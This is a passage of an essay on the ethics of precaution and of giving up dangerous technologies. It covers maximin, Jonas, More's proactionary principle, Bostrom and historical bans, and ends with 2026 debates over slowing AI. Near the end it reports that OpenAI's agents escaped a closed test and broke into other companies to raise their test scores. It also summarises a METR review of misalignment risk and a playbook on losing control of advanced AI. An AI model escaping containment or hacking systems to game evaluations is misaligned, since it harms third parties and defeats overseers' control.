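|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 |
| 3% | 4,750 |
| 4% | 9,500 |
| 5% or more | No limit |

The size of L matters just as much. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If refusing is safe, this rule justifies a 5% chance of killing all of them only if the technology would otherwise save more than about 430 million lives. Ageing kills roughly 100,000 people a day, so a technology that ended death from ageing would save that many in about 12 years, and More could use the same arithmetic to recommend the gamble. Someone who also counted everyone who might live in future centuries would get a far larger L and reject the gamble.

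The worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. If refusing a technology is safe, people who follow the rule must refuse it however large the gain, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. If refusing still leaves a 3% risk of the same disaster, both options have the same worst outcome and the rule doesn't settle the choice. A common tie-breaker, comparing the next-worst outcomes, would even favour the technology, although adopting the technology makes the disaster more likely.

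The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting conditions set out by John Rawls, argued in 2006 that worst-case reasoning makes sense when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can secure anyway, and face an option whose worst outcome is unacceptable. In *Enough*, McKibben largely argues that people in rich countries should care little about further gains. Max More could not accept that, because he saw ageing as a catastrophe already under way.

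### Jonas on gambling with humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984) that when humanity's existence is at stake, forecasts of bad outcomes should count for more than forecasts of good ones.

Jonas starts from the premise that modern technology has such large and lasting effects that past experience is a poor guide to them. Evolution works in many small steps, so its mistakes are survivable, whereas engineers take a few enormous steps and leave little time for correction. He also argues that a new technology gains momentum, so people who were free to start it may find it much harder to stop.

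Jonas's main argument is that nobody has the right to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. People may gamble with their own property or lives, and sometimes with other people's interests, since almost every action affects others. But future people cannot consent to a bet on humanity's existence, and Jonas thought humanity had a duty to go on existing. The word "essence" extends the rule to technologies that would leave people alive but change what they are, which was McKibben's worry about engineered children.

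Jonas allowed a leader to risk everything only to prevent annihilation, not to make life better, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. In the worked example, he would not accept any chance of extinction in exchange for the gain of 100.

Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear". People often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it, so he wanted them to picture bad outcomes deliberately. This helps people find dangers but is less useful for ranking them, because they can imagine almost any invention ending humanity. Jonas's exception also helps his opponents. An AI developer can claim that it is not gambling merely for improvement, because its systems will prevent a worse catastrophe, such as an engineered plague. Someone must then estimate both dangers before Jonas's rule can settle the matter, and that requires the probabilities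 he hoped to do without.

### Weak precaution, strong precaution and More's alternative

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This leaves them plenty of room to weigh costs, and it doesn't determine whether they should ban a particular technology.

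The Wingspread statement, which scientists and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin in the late 1990s, is a strong version of the precautionary principle. It covers any threat of harm, not only serious harm, and places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Mander's rule that a technology is guilty until its makers prove it innocent is another.

More devised his proactionary principle as a replacement after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute. In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. His other main rules are:

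- Estimate the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and the risks of whatever replaces it.
- Treat natural dangers on the same basis as those that people create.
- Deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.
- Consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable, and keep them in proportion.
- Put risks to people, and to other intelligent life, ahead of risks to other species.
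- Set a date for looking at each decision again.

More argues that strict precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. This is a fair warning against requiring proof of complete safety, which no experiment could supply. But many early users of X-rays suffered burns and cancers before hospitals adopted shielding, and weak precaution would have led hospitals to adopt it sooner without giving up the machines.

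More's principle has a gap where Joy's argument is strongest, on technologies that could end humanity. Because such a technology has no record of doing so, the danger will always look hypothetical beside malaria or cancer. More does tell decision-makers to give priority to irreversible harm, but only after the danger has passed his test of significant probability, and he never says whether a 2% chance would pass.

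### Sunstein's objection and the value of waiting

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that, taken literally, it forbids every option, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Approving an engineered crop may harm wildlife, but banning it may leave people hungry. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. In the worked example with a 3% background risk, strong precaution rules out both accepting the technology and refusing it.

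Sunstein thought campaigners avoided this paralysis only by overlooking some of the dangers. People notice risks that are new, vivid or artificial, and tend to assume that nature is benign. This describes some of the campaigns well. Campaigners can answer that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so a company that releases a dangerous organism is more to blame than a regulator who delays a useful one. Most people accept some version of that distinction, though it is easier to defend for a single accident than for a delay that leads to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

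A better reply rests on irreversibility. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open has a value of its own when people cannot undo a decision and expect to know more later. Suppose L is 1,000. Going ahead now has an expected value of 95 − 50, or 45, which is better than never going ahead. But suppose ten years of research would reveal for certain whether the disaster will happen. If society waits and proceeds only on good news, it has a 95% chance of gaining 100 and no chance of losing 1,000. Waiting is therefore worth 95 minus the value lost to the delay, and it is the best choice unless that lost value exceeds 50.

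This argument supports a moratorium with research much better than it supports a permanent ban. If nobody learns anything during the delay, society has postponed the benefits for nothing. Learning may also require somebody to use the technology first, as North Americans did with genetically engineered food.

As More insisted, delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die waiting for a treatment. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, as long as governments also counted the costs of those precautions. He therefore disagreed with Joy less than his attack on the precautionary principle suggests.

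### Twenty small risks

Regulators usually judge one technology at a time. If they approve twenty, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that none does is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one disaster. With 35 such technologies, at least one disaster is more likely than not.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If a single safeguard either worked for all twenty technologies or failed for all of them, the chance of disaster would stay at 2%. The 33% total also doesn't prove that any of the approvals was a mistake. Someone who thinks each technology is worth a 2% risk of losing L should be willing to accept the combined risk for the combined benefits. But many people who would ignore a 2% risk would refuse a 33% one, and a regulator who dismisses each risk as insignificant will never consider whether the combined risk is acceptable.

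Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a related argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

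Bostrom illustrated the idea by supposing that physicists had found an easy way to release nuclear energy from materials anyone could buy. Somebody would soon have destroyed a city, and then somebody else would have destroyed another. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from acting, the world cannot reliably solve its hardest problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

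*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies similar arithmetic to people instead of inventions. Its model depends on how many individuals or groups could end civilisation and how likely each is to do it, by accident or on purpose. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. The model assumes that the weapon never fails, which is too pessimistic for any weapon so far. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use anthrax, for example, failed.

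These arguments do not by themselves justify giving up technology. At most, they show that technologies need to be judged together as well as separately. Bostrom thought a general halt was neither realistic nor desirable, and proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The 2017 model supports this approach, because in it good defences reduce the number of people able to end civilisation. A society that stopped developing technology would also go without vaccines and detectors it might need against technologies already within reach that could destroy it.

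### Why deep ecologists reject the calculation

Deep ecologists' objection does not depend on the numbers. The worked example counts the 95% case as a success, but if the technology is an engineered fish that replaces the wild salmon, deep ecologists would count that same outcome as a loss.

The deep ecology platform denies that people have any right to reduce the richness of life except to meet vital needs. This limits what people may do in pursuit of benefits, much as a ban on slavery applies even if slavery raises the harvest. An economist who subtracted something from the benefits for the vanished salmon would therefore not answer the objection. More's principle is no more neutral, since it places people above other species before the weighing begins.

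Psychologists call a choice of this kind a taboo trade-off. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene editing in farming, describes how people may refuse to choose when they find the question repugnant.

Deep ecologists can reasonably refuse to put a price on a species, but they cannot avoid comparing risks. Almost any building project has some tiny chance of eliminating a rare insect. A rule against every such chance would forbid nearly everything, as Sunstein would point out, so any workable rule has to allow some small chances, and someone has to decide how small. The gene drive that might save Hawaii's birds also requires comparing risks, because releasing it and withholding it both put part of nature at risk.

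### Whether opponents weigh consequences

For *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016), Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed American adults in mid-2013 and kept the answers of 859 who had paid attention to the questions. Of the 803 they could classify, 64% opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". These absolute opponents reported more disgust at the thought of someone eating engineered food, averaging 5.5 on a nine-point scale, against 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters.

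Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Among the supposed absolutists, the belief that engineered food is risky predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did, and it was a stronger predictor for them than for other opponents. Gray and Schein suggested that people reject the idea of a harmless, beneficial version because they cannot imagine one. Most people would also say that child prostitution should be illegal however great the benefits, even though they oppose it because it harms children.

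People may oppose engineered food because they think it is dangerous, or think it dangerous because they already oppose it. A survey taken at one moment cannot easily separate the two. The original researchers published a rejoinder and later repeated the questions in three countries, using nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France wanted a ban regardless of consequences. These people were also more willing to campaign against the food, so they may have political influence out of proportion to their numbers.

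An experiment on nanotechnology shows how values can affect people who do weigh risks and benefits. In December 2006, Kahan, Braman and colleagues questioned 1,862 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008). About 1,500 read only a brief neutral description of it. About 350 also read one paragraph on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. The researchers then asked everyone whether the risks or the benefits were greater and scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for answers that favored the benefits.

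On average, the extra information made no difference, with scores of 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But it had opposite effects on two groups. Among people who favoured free markets and respected established authority, the average was 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, it was 2.73 without the information and 2.57 with it. The journal version of the study appeared in 2009.

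These differences on a four-point scale are modest, and the informed group was small once the researchers had divided it by outlook. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people will come to support a technology as they learn about it. In the group that read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that, so they were probably people who already worried less about risk.

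In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, de Mello and colleagues recently asked similar questions about AI. They surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses, including art, legal work and companionship. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright, and most of those opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences. When participants returned up to 573 days later, those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less in a task where it would have helped them.

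The same team analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI comparable to those about engineered food and vaccines. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers suggest that someone who offers several weak reasons for opposing AI is probably feeling and not thinking. That goes too far, since a person with a well-founded moral belief may give poor practical reasons for it simply because they expect practical reasons to be more persuasive.

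Other evidence suggests that most opposition to AI would fade if the technology worked better. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes an October 2025 study by Simon Friis and James Riley, who surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants supported replacing people with today's AI in 30% of the occupations. When they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply, the figure rose to 58%. They still opposed replacing clergy, childcare workers and therapists, among others.

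Because the same people answered both questions, some may have changed their answers to seem open-minded. Kahan and colleagues used separate groups to avoid that problem. The two AI studies also measured different things. De Mello's team asked opponents whether any evidence could change their minds, while Friis and Riley looked at how support changed across the whole public. Most people could be persuadable even if most committed opponents are not.

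None of these surveys specifically sampled deep ecologists or neo-Luddites. Sessions would probably have counted as an absolute opponent of replacing wild salmon, but Joy would not, because he objected to the danger. Holding a view regardless of consequences is not irrational, as opposition to slavery and child prostitution shows. But good safety results are unlikely to change the minds of campaigners who hold such views while arguing mainly about health risks, and their critics are likely to notice the mismatch.

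### AI's benefits and dangers in 2026

Some of AI's benefits now have the kind of evidence that doctors demand of a new drug. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists who used AI or to the usual reading of each scan by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

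No one can run a trial like that on a catastrophe, so the evidence on AI's worst dangers consists of tests, incidents and expert judgement. Anthropic published a risk report claiming that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their makers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

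The dangers METR was considering should be weighed against the benefits of general systems, in programming and mathematics for example, rather than directly against the Swedish result. The screening program does little besides read X-rays, so a country could keep it while restricting the most powerful general systems. Kaczynski thought this kind of separation was impossible, but advocates of selective relinquishment depend on it.

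METR's reasoning also means that today's low risk may not last. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, each improvement removes some of the protection. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how an advanced system might eventually have enough ability, and enough access to important institutions, that a single malfunction or misaligned goal would cause people to lose control of it. Only a small minority of the possible futures it surveys remain safe for as long as the system is in use. Nobody knows how likely each of those futures is, so this share is not the probability of staying safe. It is still a reason to repeat the calculation for every new generation of models, as More's principle recommends, and to delay a release when the delay would give researchers time to find out whether the safeguards work.

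## Whether a technology can be stopped, and at what price

A developer that delays a release to test its safeguards achieves little if a rival releases something just as dangerous in the meantime. Opponents of relinquishment argue more generally that competition will defeat any voluntary agreement to stop a useful technology, and that a government strong enough to stop it by force would itself be a catastrophe.

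### Competition and the totalitarian state

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought work would continue even if every government in the world were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that any safety rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

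Kaczynski's theory of competition leads to much the same conclusion, but he wanted a revolution, while Vinge hoped people could still influence how the singularity began. Vinge assumes that someone else can build the technology and will do so soon. If only three or four organisations can build it, and they can monitor one another, an agreement might hold. If the next developer would need another 20 years, a ban would give people that long to prepare.

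*Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) cites Ray Kurzweil's worry in *The Singularity Is Near* that enforcing bans on whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian state. Max More had raised a similar objection in 2000, in Extropy Institute's reply to Bill Joy, where he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

This objection weakens Vinge's, because if a tyrant could stop a technology, then stopping it is possible, though difficult. How difficult depends on how many people could break the ban in secret. A government that bans home brewing has to watch every kitchen, while one that bans nuclear reactors has to watch only a few large building sites.

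### Kurzweil's two kinds of relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted some forms of relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says that he and Joy agreed about the dangers but disagreed about "granularity", meaning how much to give up. He thought broad relinquishment, which abandons a whole field, could not work for nanotechnology because the field grows out of thousands of engineers in different industries making things smaller, rather than a single project. He expected a ban to drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

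Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular uses or designs within a field. Kurzweil's example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design by Ralph Merkle, each machine would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them.

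Kurzweil's examples are sensible, but his own objections to broad rules also apply to narrow ones. A terrorist can ignore either kind, and compliance with narrow rules may be harder to check, since legal and illegal laboratories use the same equipment. Kurzweil accepted that his approach also needed regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words. He and Joy therefore both proposed giving up some privacy.

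He took comfort from the record of computer viruses, whose harm he put at far less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers. He expected people to respond much more vigorously to a self-copying threat that could kill. They probably would, but people could repair their computers and learn from each attack, and they might not get a second chance after an engineered plague.

### Verdoux compares the options

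Other transhumanists developed the argument about secret work. Verdoux quotes the philosopher Mark Walker, who compared a ban on genetic engineering to the American prohibition of alcohol. Walker argued that Prohibition failed partly because the knowledge and equipment for brewing were everywhere, and that hobbyists were likewise already experimenting with DNA at home. He added that no country would give up genetic engineering without good assurance that the others would too. In *Against Relinquishment*, Cortese (2013) argues that a ban is never global without a world government, which he also distrusts, so a democracy that bans a technology leaves it to places with less oversight. He prefers to speed up protective technologies.

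Verdoux's article is more unusual, because he accepts much of the opponents' case. He denies that technology has steadily improved human life, and he counts about 23 kinds of existential risk today, nearly all created by technology, compared with one or two before 1945. He also defends neo-Luddites against Kurzweil, who liked to ask who would want to return to the short, diseased lives of a few centuries ago. Verdoux replies that neo-Luddites want to give up certain technologies, not to live in the 17th century. Anarcho-primitivists do want to go back, but to hunting and gathering before farming. According to the anthropologist Mark Cohen, those hunter-gatherers were often healthier than later Europeans.

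He then compares four ways forward and asks which is least likely to end in extinction:

- Broad relinquishment would drive research underground, where amateurs would work without a laboratory's precautions.
- A policy that Walker called "steady-as-she-goes" would forbid people to re-engineer themselves but allow them to re-engineer the world. Verdoux associates it with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. It would leave the dangerous technologies in place.
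- A return to hunting and gathering would starve most of the people now alive, and Verdoux finds that morally repugnant.
- Transhumanism would also make extinction more likely, but he thinks by less than the others, because people with enhanced minds would be better at managing the dangers.

Verdoux's position, which he calls "rational capitulationism", depends on two guesses. He assumes that an underground hobbyist is more dangerous than a well-funded professional, but many dangerous projects need money, suppliers and a large staff, which are hard to assemble in secret. He also assumes that more intelligent people would be more careful, but they would also be able to build better weapons, and he gives no probabilities for comparing the two effects.

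### Six attempts at restraint

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Tokugawa Japan the most famous example of a society refusing a useful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in huge numbers for the civil wars. After the Tokugawa family won those wars, it took control of the main gunsmiths from 1607 and required its permission for their orders. Production dwindled, and when American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's guns were badly out of date. Perrin overstated the case, since later historians have found that lords kept their arsenals and farmers kept many guns to scare off wild boar. But the government did hold back the development of a weapon for about 250 years. It could do so because it had beaten its rivals at home, restricted foreign contact and faced no invader, and the restraint ended when a foreign threat appeared.

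In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules graded by risk. The American government adopted a stricter form of these rules in 1976 and later relaxed them. The halt held because few laboratories could do the work, the scientists had proposed it themselves, and they expected it to be short. Their compliance for seven months is little evidence of whether they would have complied for 20 years.

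President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. He gave up little, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has held reasonably well among countries that also thought they were giving up little, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the deception worked for years because, without inspections, such a plant can pass for a vaccine factory.

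Human reproductive cloning is the most complete success in stopping a technology. In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and dozens of countries then outlawed the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned baby. Most people find the idea repellent, few infertile couples need it, and it would be dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Embryo gene editing shows how much the lack of demand matters. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try editing in a pregnancy, but it promised children protected from disease. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

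Several countries have given up nuclear power. Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% in 1978 not to switch on a finished reactor, and it has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Reactors are easy to find and need a government licence, so closing them took no unusual police powers. A country can also act alone, because it can buy electricity or make it in other ways, and its neighbours gain no power over it by keeping their own reactors. But a country that acts alone does not bind others. China is still building reactors, and some countries that had planned to give up nuclear power have dropped those plans.

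The Amish, a Christian group with more than 400,000 members in North America, decide congregation by congregation which machines to adopt, based on whether a device would weaken the community. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, leaders banned telephones from homes around 1910 but later let neighbours share one in an outdoor booth. Many congregations allow a tractor engine to power equipment at the barn but not a tractor in the fields, where it would replace neighbours' help. These rules have lasted a century without police enforcement because people choose as adults whether to join, and about 85% of Amish children do. But members who break the rules may be shunned, and the group relies on hospitals, roads and an army that other Americans provide. The Amish have shown that people can select among technologies, which Kaczynski thought impossible, but they have done so only within a larger society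 that is much less selective.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024 tried to act at an earlier stage than anyone else in these cases. They thought building one was at least a decade away and would require large investments. There was also no company that depended on mirror bacteria and no army known to want them.

Researchers discussed the warning at large meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, listed mirror life among the year's dangers and complained that countries still had no joint plan for it. Nobody has announced creating a mirror cell.

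Scientists have found it hard to agree on where to stop research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Mirror-image proteins could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can already build small ones without any living cell. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make larger ones much cheaper, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium. Some researchers want to stop before building the ribosome, and others only before building a complete cell. Fine-grained relinquishment will often run into this problem, because the research it allows makes the dangerous next step easier.

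### What the successes have in common

| Case | Easy to see | Few able to do it | Weak demand | Shared disgust or fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Partly | Yes | Yes, in peacetime | Disputed | Restricted for about 250 years |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | No | Some fear | Halted for seven months |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes | In most countries | Yes | Mostly held; the Soviet Union cheated |
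| Human cloning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No, but substitutes exist | Divided | Stopped in a few countries |
| Amish rules | Yes, to neighbours | No | No | No, a shared purpose | Kept for a century |
| Mirror bacteria | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known attempt since 2024 |
| Most advanced AI | Partly | Yes, for now | No | Divided | Undecided |

Most of the restraints that lasted were on technologies in weak demand. Weak demand also explains why some campaigns against seeds succeeded, since companies could use contracts instead of sterile seeds. Someone who agrees with Vinge could reasonably object that giving up things few people want proves little. None of these technologies offered the money and military power that AI does. But the cases refute the simpler claim that whatever can be built will be built promptly. They also show that demand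 can change, as it did in Japan when the wars ended.

AI meets two of the conditions well. A handful of companies train the strongest systems, and one company in Taiwan makes most of their advanced chips. The training happens in data centres large enough to see from space, so inspectors could find them without searching private homes. But outsiders cannot tell whether the computers are serving customers or training a more powerful system. A finished system can be copied, and as chips and methods improve, more people will be able to train a dangerous one. Demand for AI is enormous, and there is no shared disgust at it. An agreement to slow the leading companies therefore looks feasible for some years, but a permanent worldwide ban would become harder to enforce every year.

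### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

Some people who build AI began asking for such an agreement in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two other companies to improve their test scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its own training, and its head, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

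A week later, AI workers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies had signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints most of the wording. The signatories feared that automated research would improve AI faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask for them to be used.

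Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits and then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

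Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a law that Amodei outlined at the end of November, which would apply only to the leading companies. They would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would check it. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. A company that made a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no figures.

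Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out is only 14 days. The postponement is evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But the waiting period is much shorter than the proposed 60 to 90 days, which suggests that a company will do much less if its rivals don't join it.

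### Pacing, pausing and giving up

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as conditions change, whereas a pause stops progress and resumes it later, perhaps in a worse position. Relinquishment differs from both because no restart is planned. Joy wanted people to give up certain research because he thought some knowledge too dangerous to have, while Amodei expects the leading companies to reach the same abilities later and more safely.

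| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Superintelligence permanently; the rest until federal rules exist |

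More than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 letter by the time AI Safety Newsletter described it. They asked for a moratorium, which might never end if scientists could not agree. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are closer to Joy's idea of relinquishment, because their bill would permanently give up one kind of AI. The rest would be paused and could resume under regulation.

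In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that only the first reason concerns rivals, and asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined. The question is fair, because someone who would refuse even then is defending AI on its merits, and arguing that a ban is impossible adds nothing to that defence.

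### Opposition from both directions

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes several of them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model will become, so regulators might approve dangerous work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked much of the plan but said Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, which did little of what Amodei recommends.

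Others think the plan would protect Anthropic from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply. That objection would be stronger against a law covering the whole industry than against one limited to the leading companies, though a small company that caught up with them would also have to comply.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies in September to "go ahead" and slow down without new laws, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He said that they set the pace themselves and would face lawsuits if their products caused a damaging attack, and he thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement. The legislators behind three state AI laws opposed relying on voluntary restraint by single companies, and wrote in a letter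 published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Sacks is right that two or three companies could do a great deal by themselves, but his advice includes no way to restrain a company that refuses to slow down.

Neither the United States nor China, the two most important governments, welcomed a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. At the end of September, however, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vinge would have expected governments to behave like this.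 But nobody yet knows how to verify the agreement they have refused, and they might decide differently if inspections worked or an accident frightened them, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened the governments that signed the first nuclear test ban the next year.

### The price of stopping and of going on

Delay can cost lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of one that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the AI that a slowdown postpones would prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then cost about 6 million lives. By the expected-value rule, the delay is worth that price if it lowers the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people by more than

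6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07%

or about one in 1,400. For a delay of 90 days the figure is about one in 5,500. Someone who thinks AI carries a 5% risk of extinction needs to believe only that a year of safety work would remove about a seventieth of it. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should reject the delay.

Amodei's waiting period would lead to fewer deaths than this, because doctors and scientists could use the new model during the wait. But the waits would add up if companies made several such models a year. A slowdown could also let a careless rival take the lead, which would increase the danger on top of the deaths caused by the delay.

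Abandoning a technology can cause deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear reactors after 2011 led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal and other fossil fuel power stations that replaced them. Nobody could identify the individual victims, so their deaths had little influence on the debate. Patients who die for lack of a treatment that nobody has yet invented are even harder to identify.

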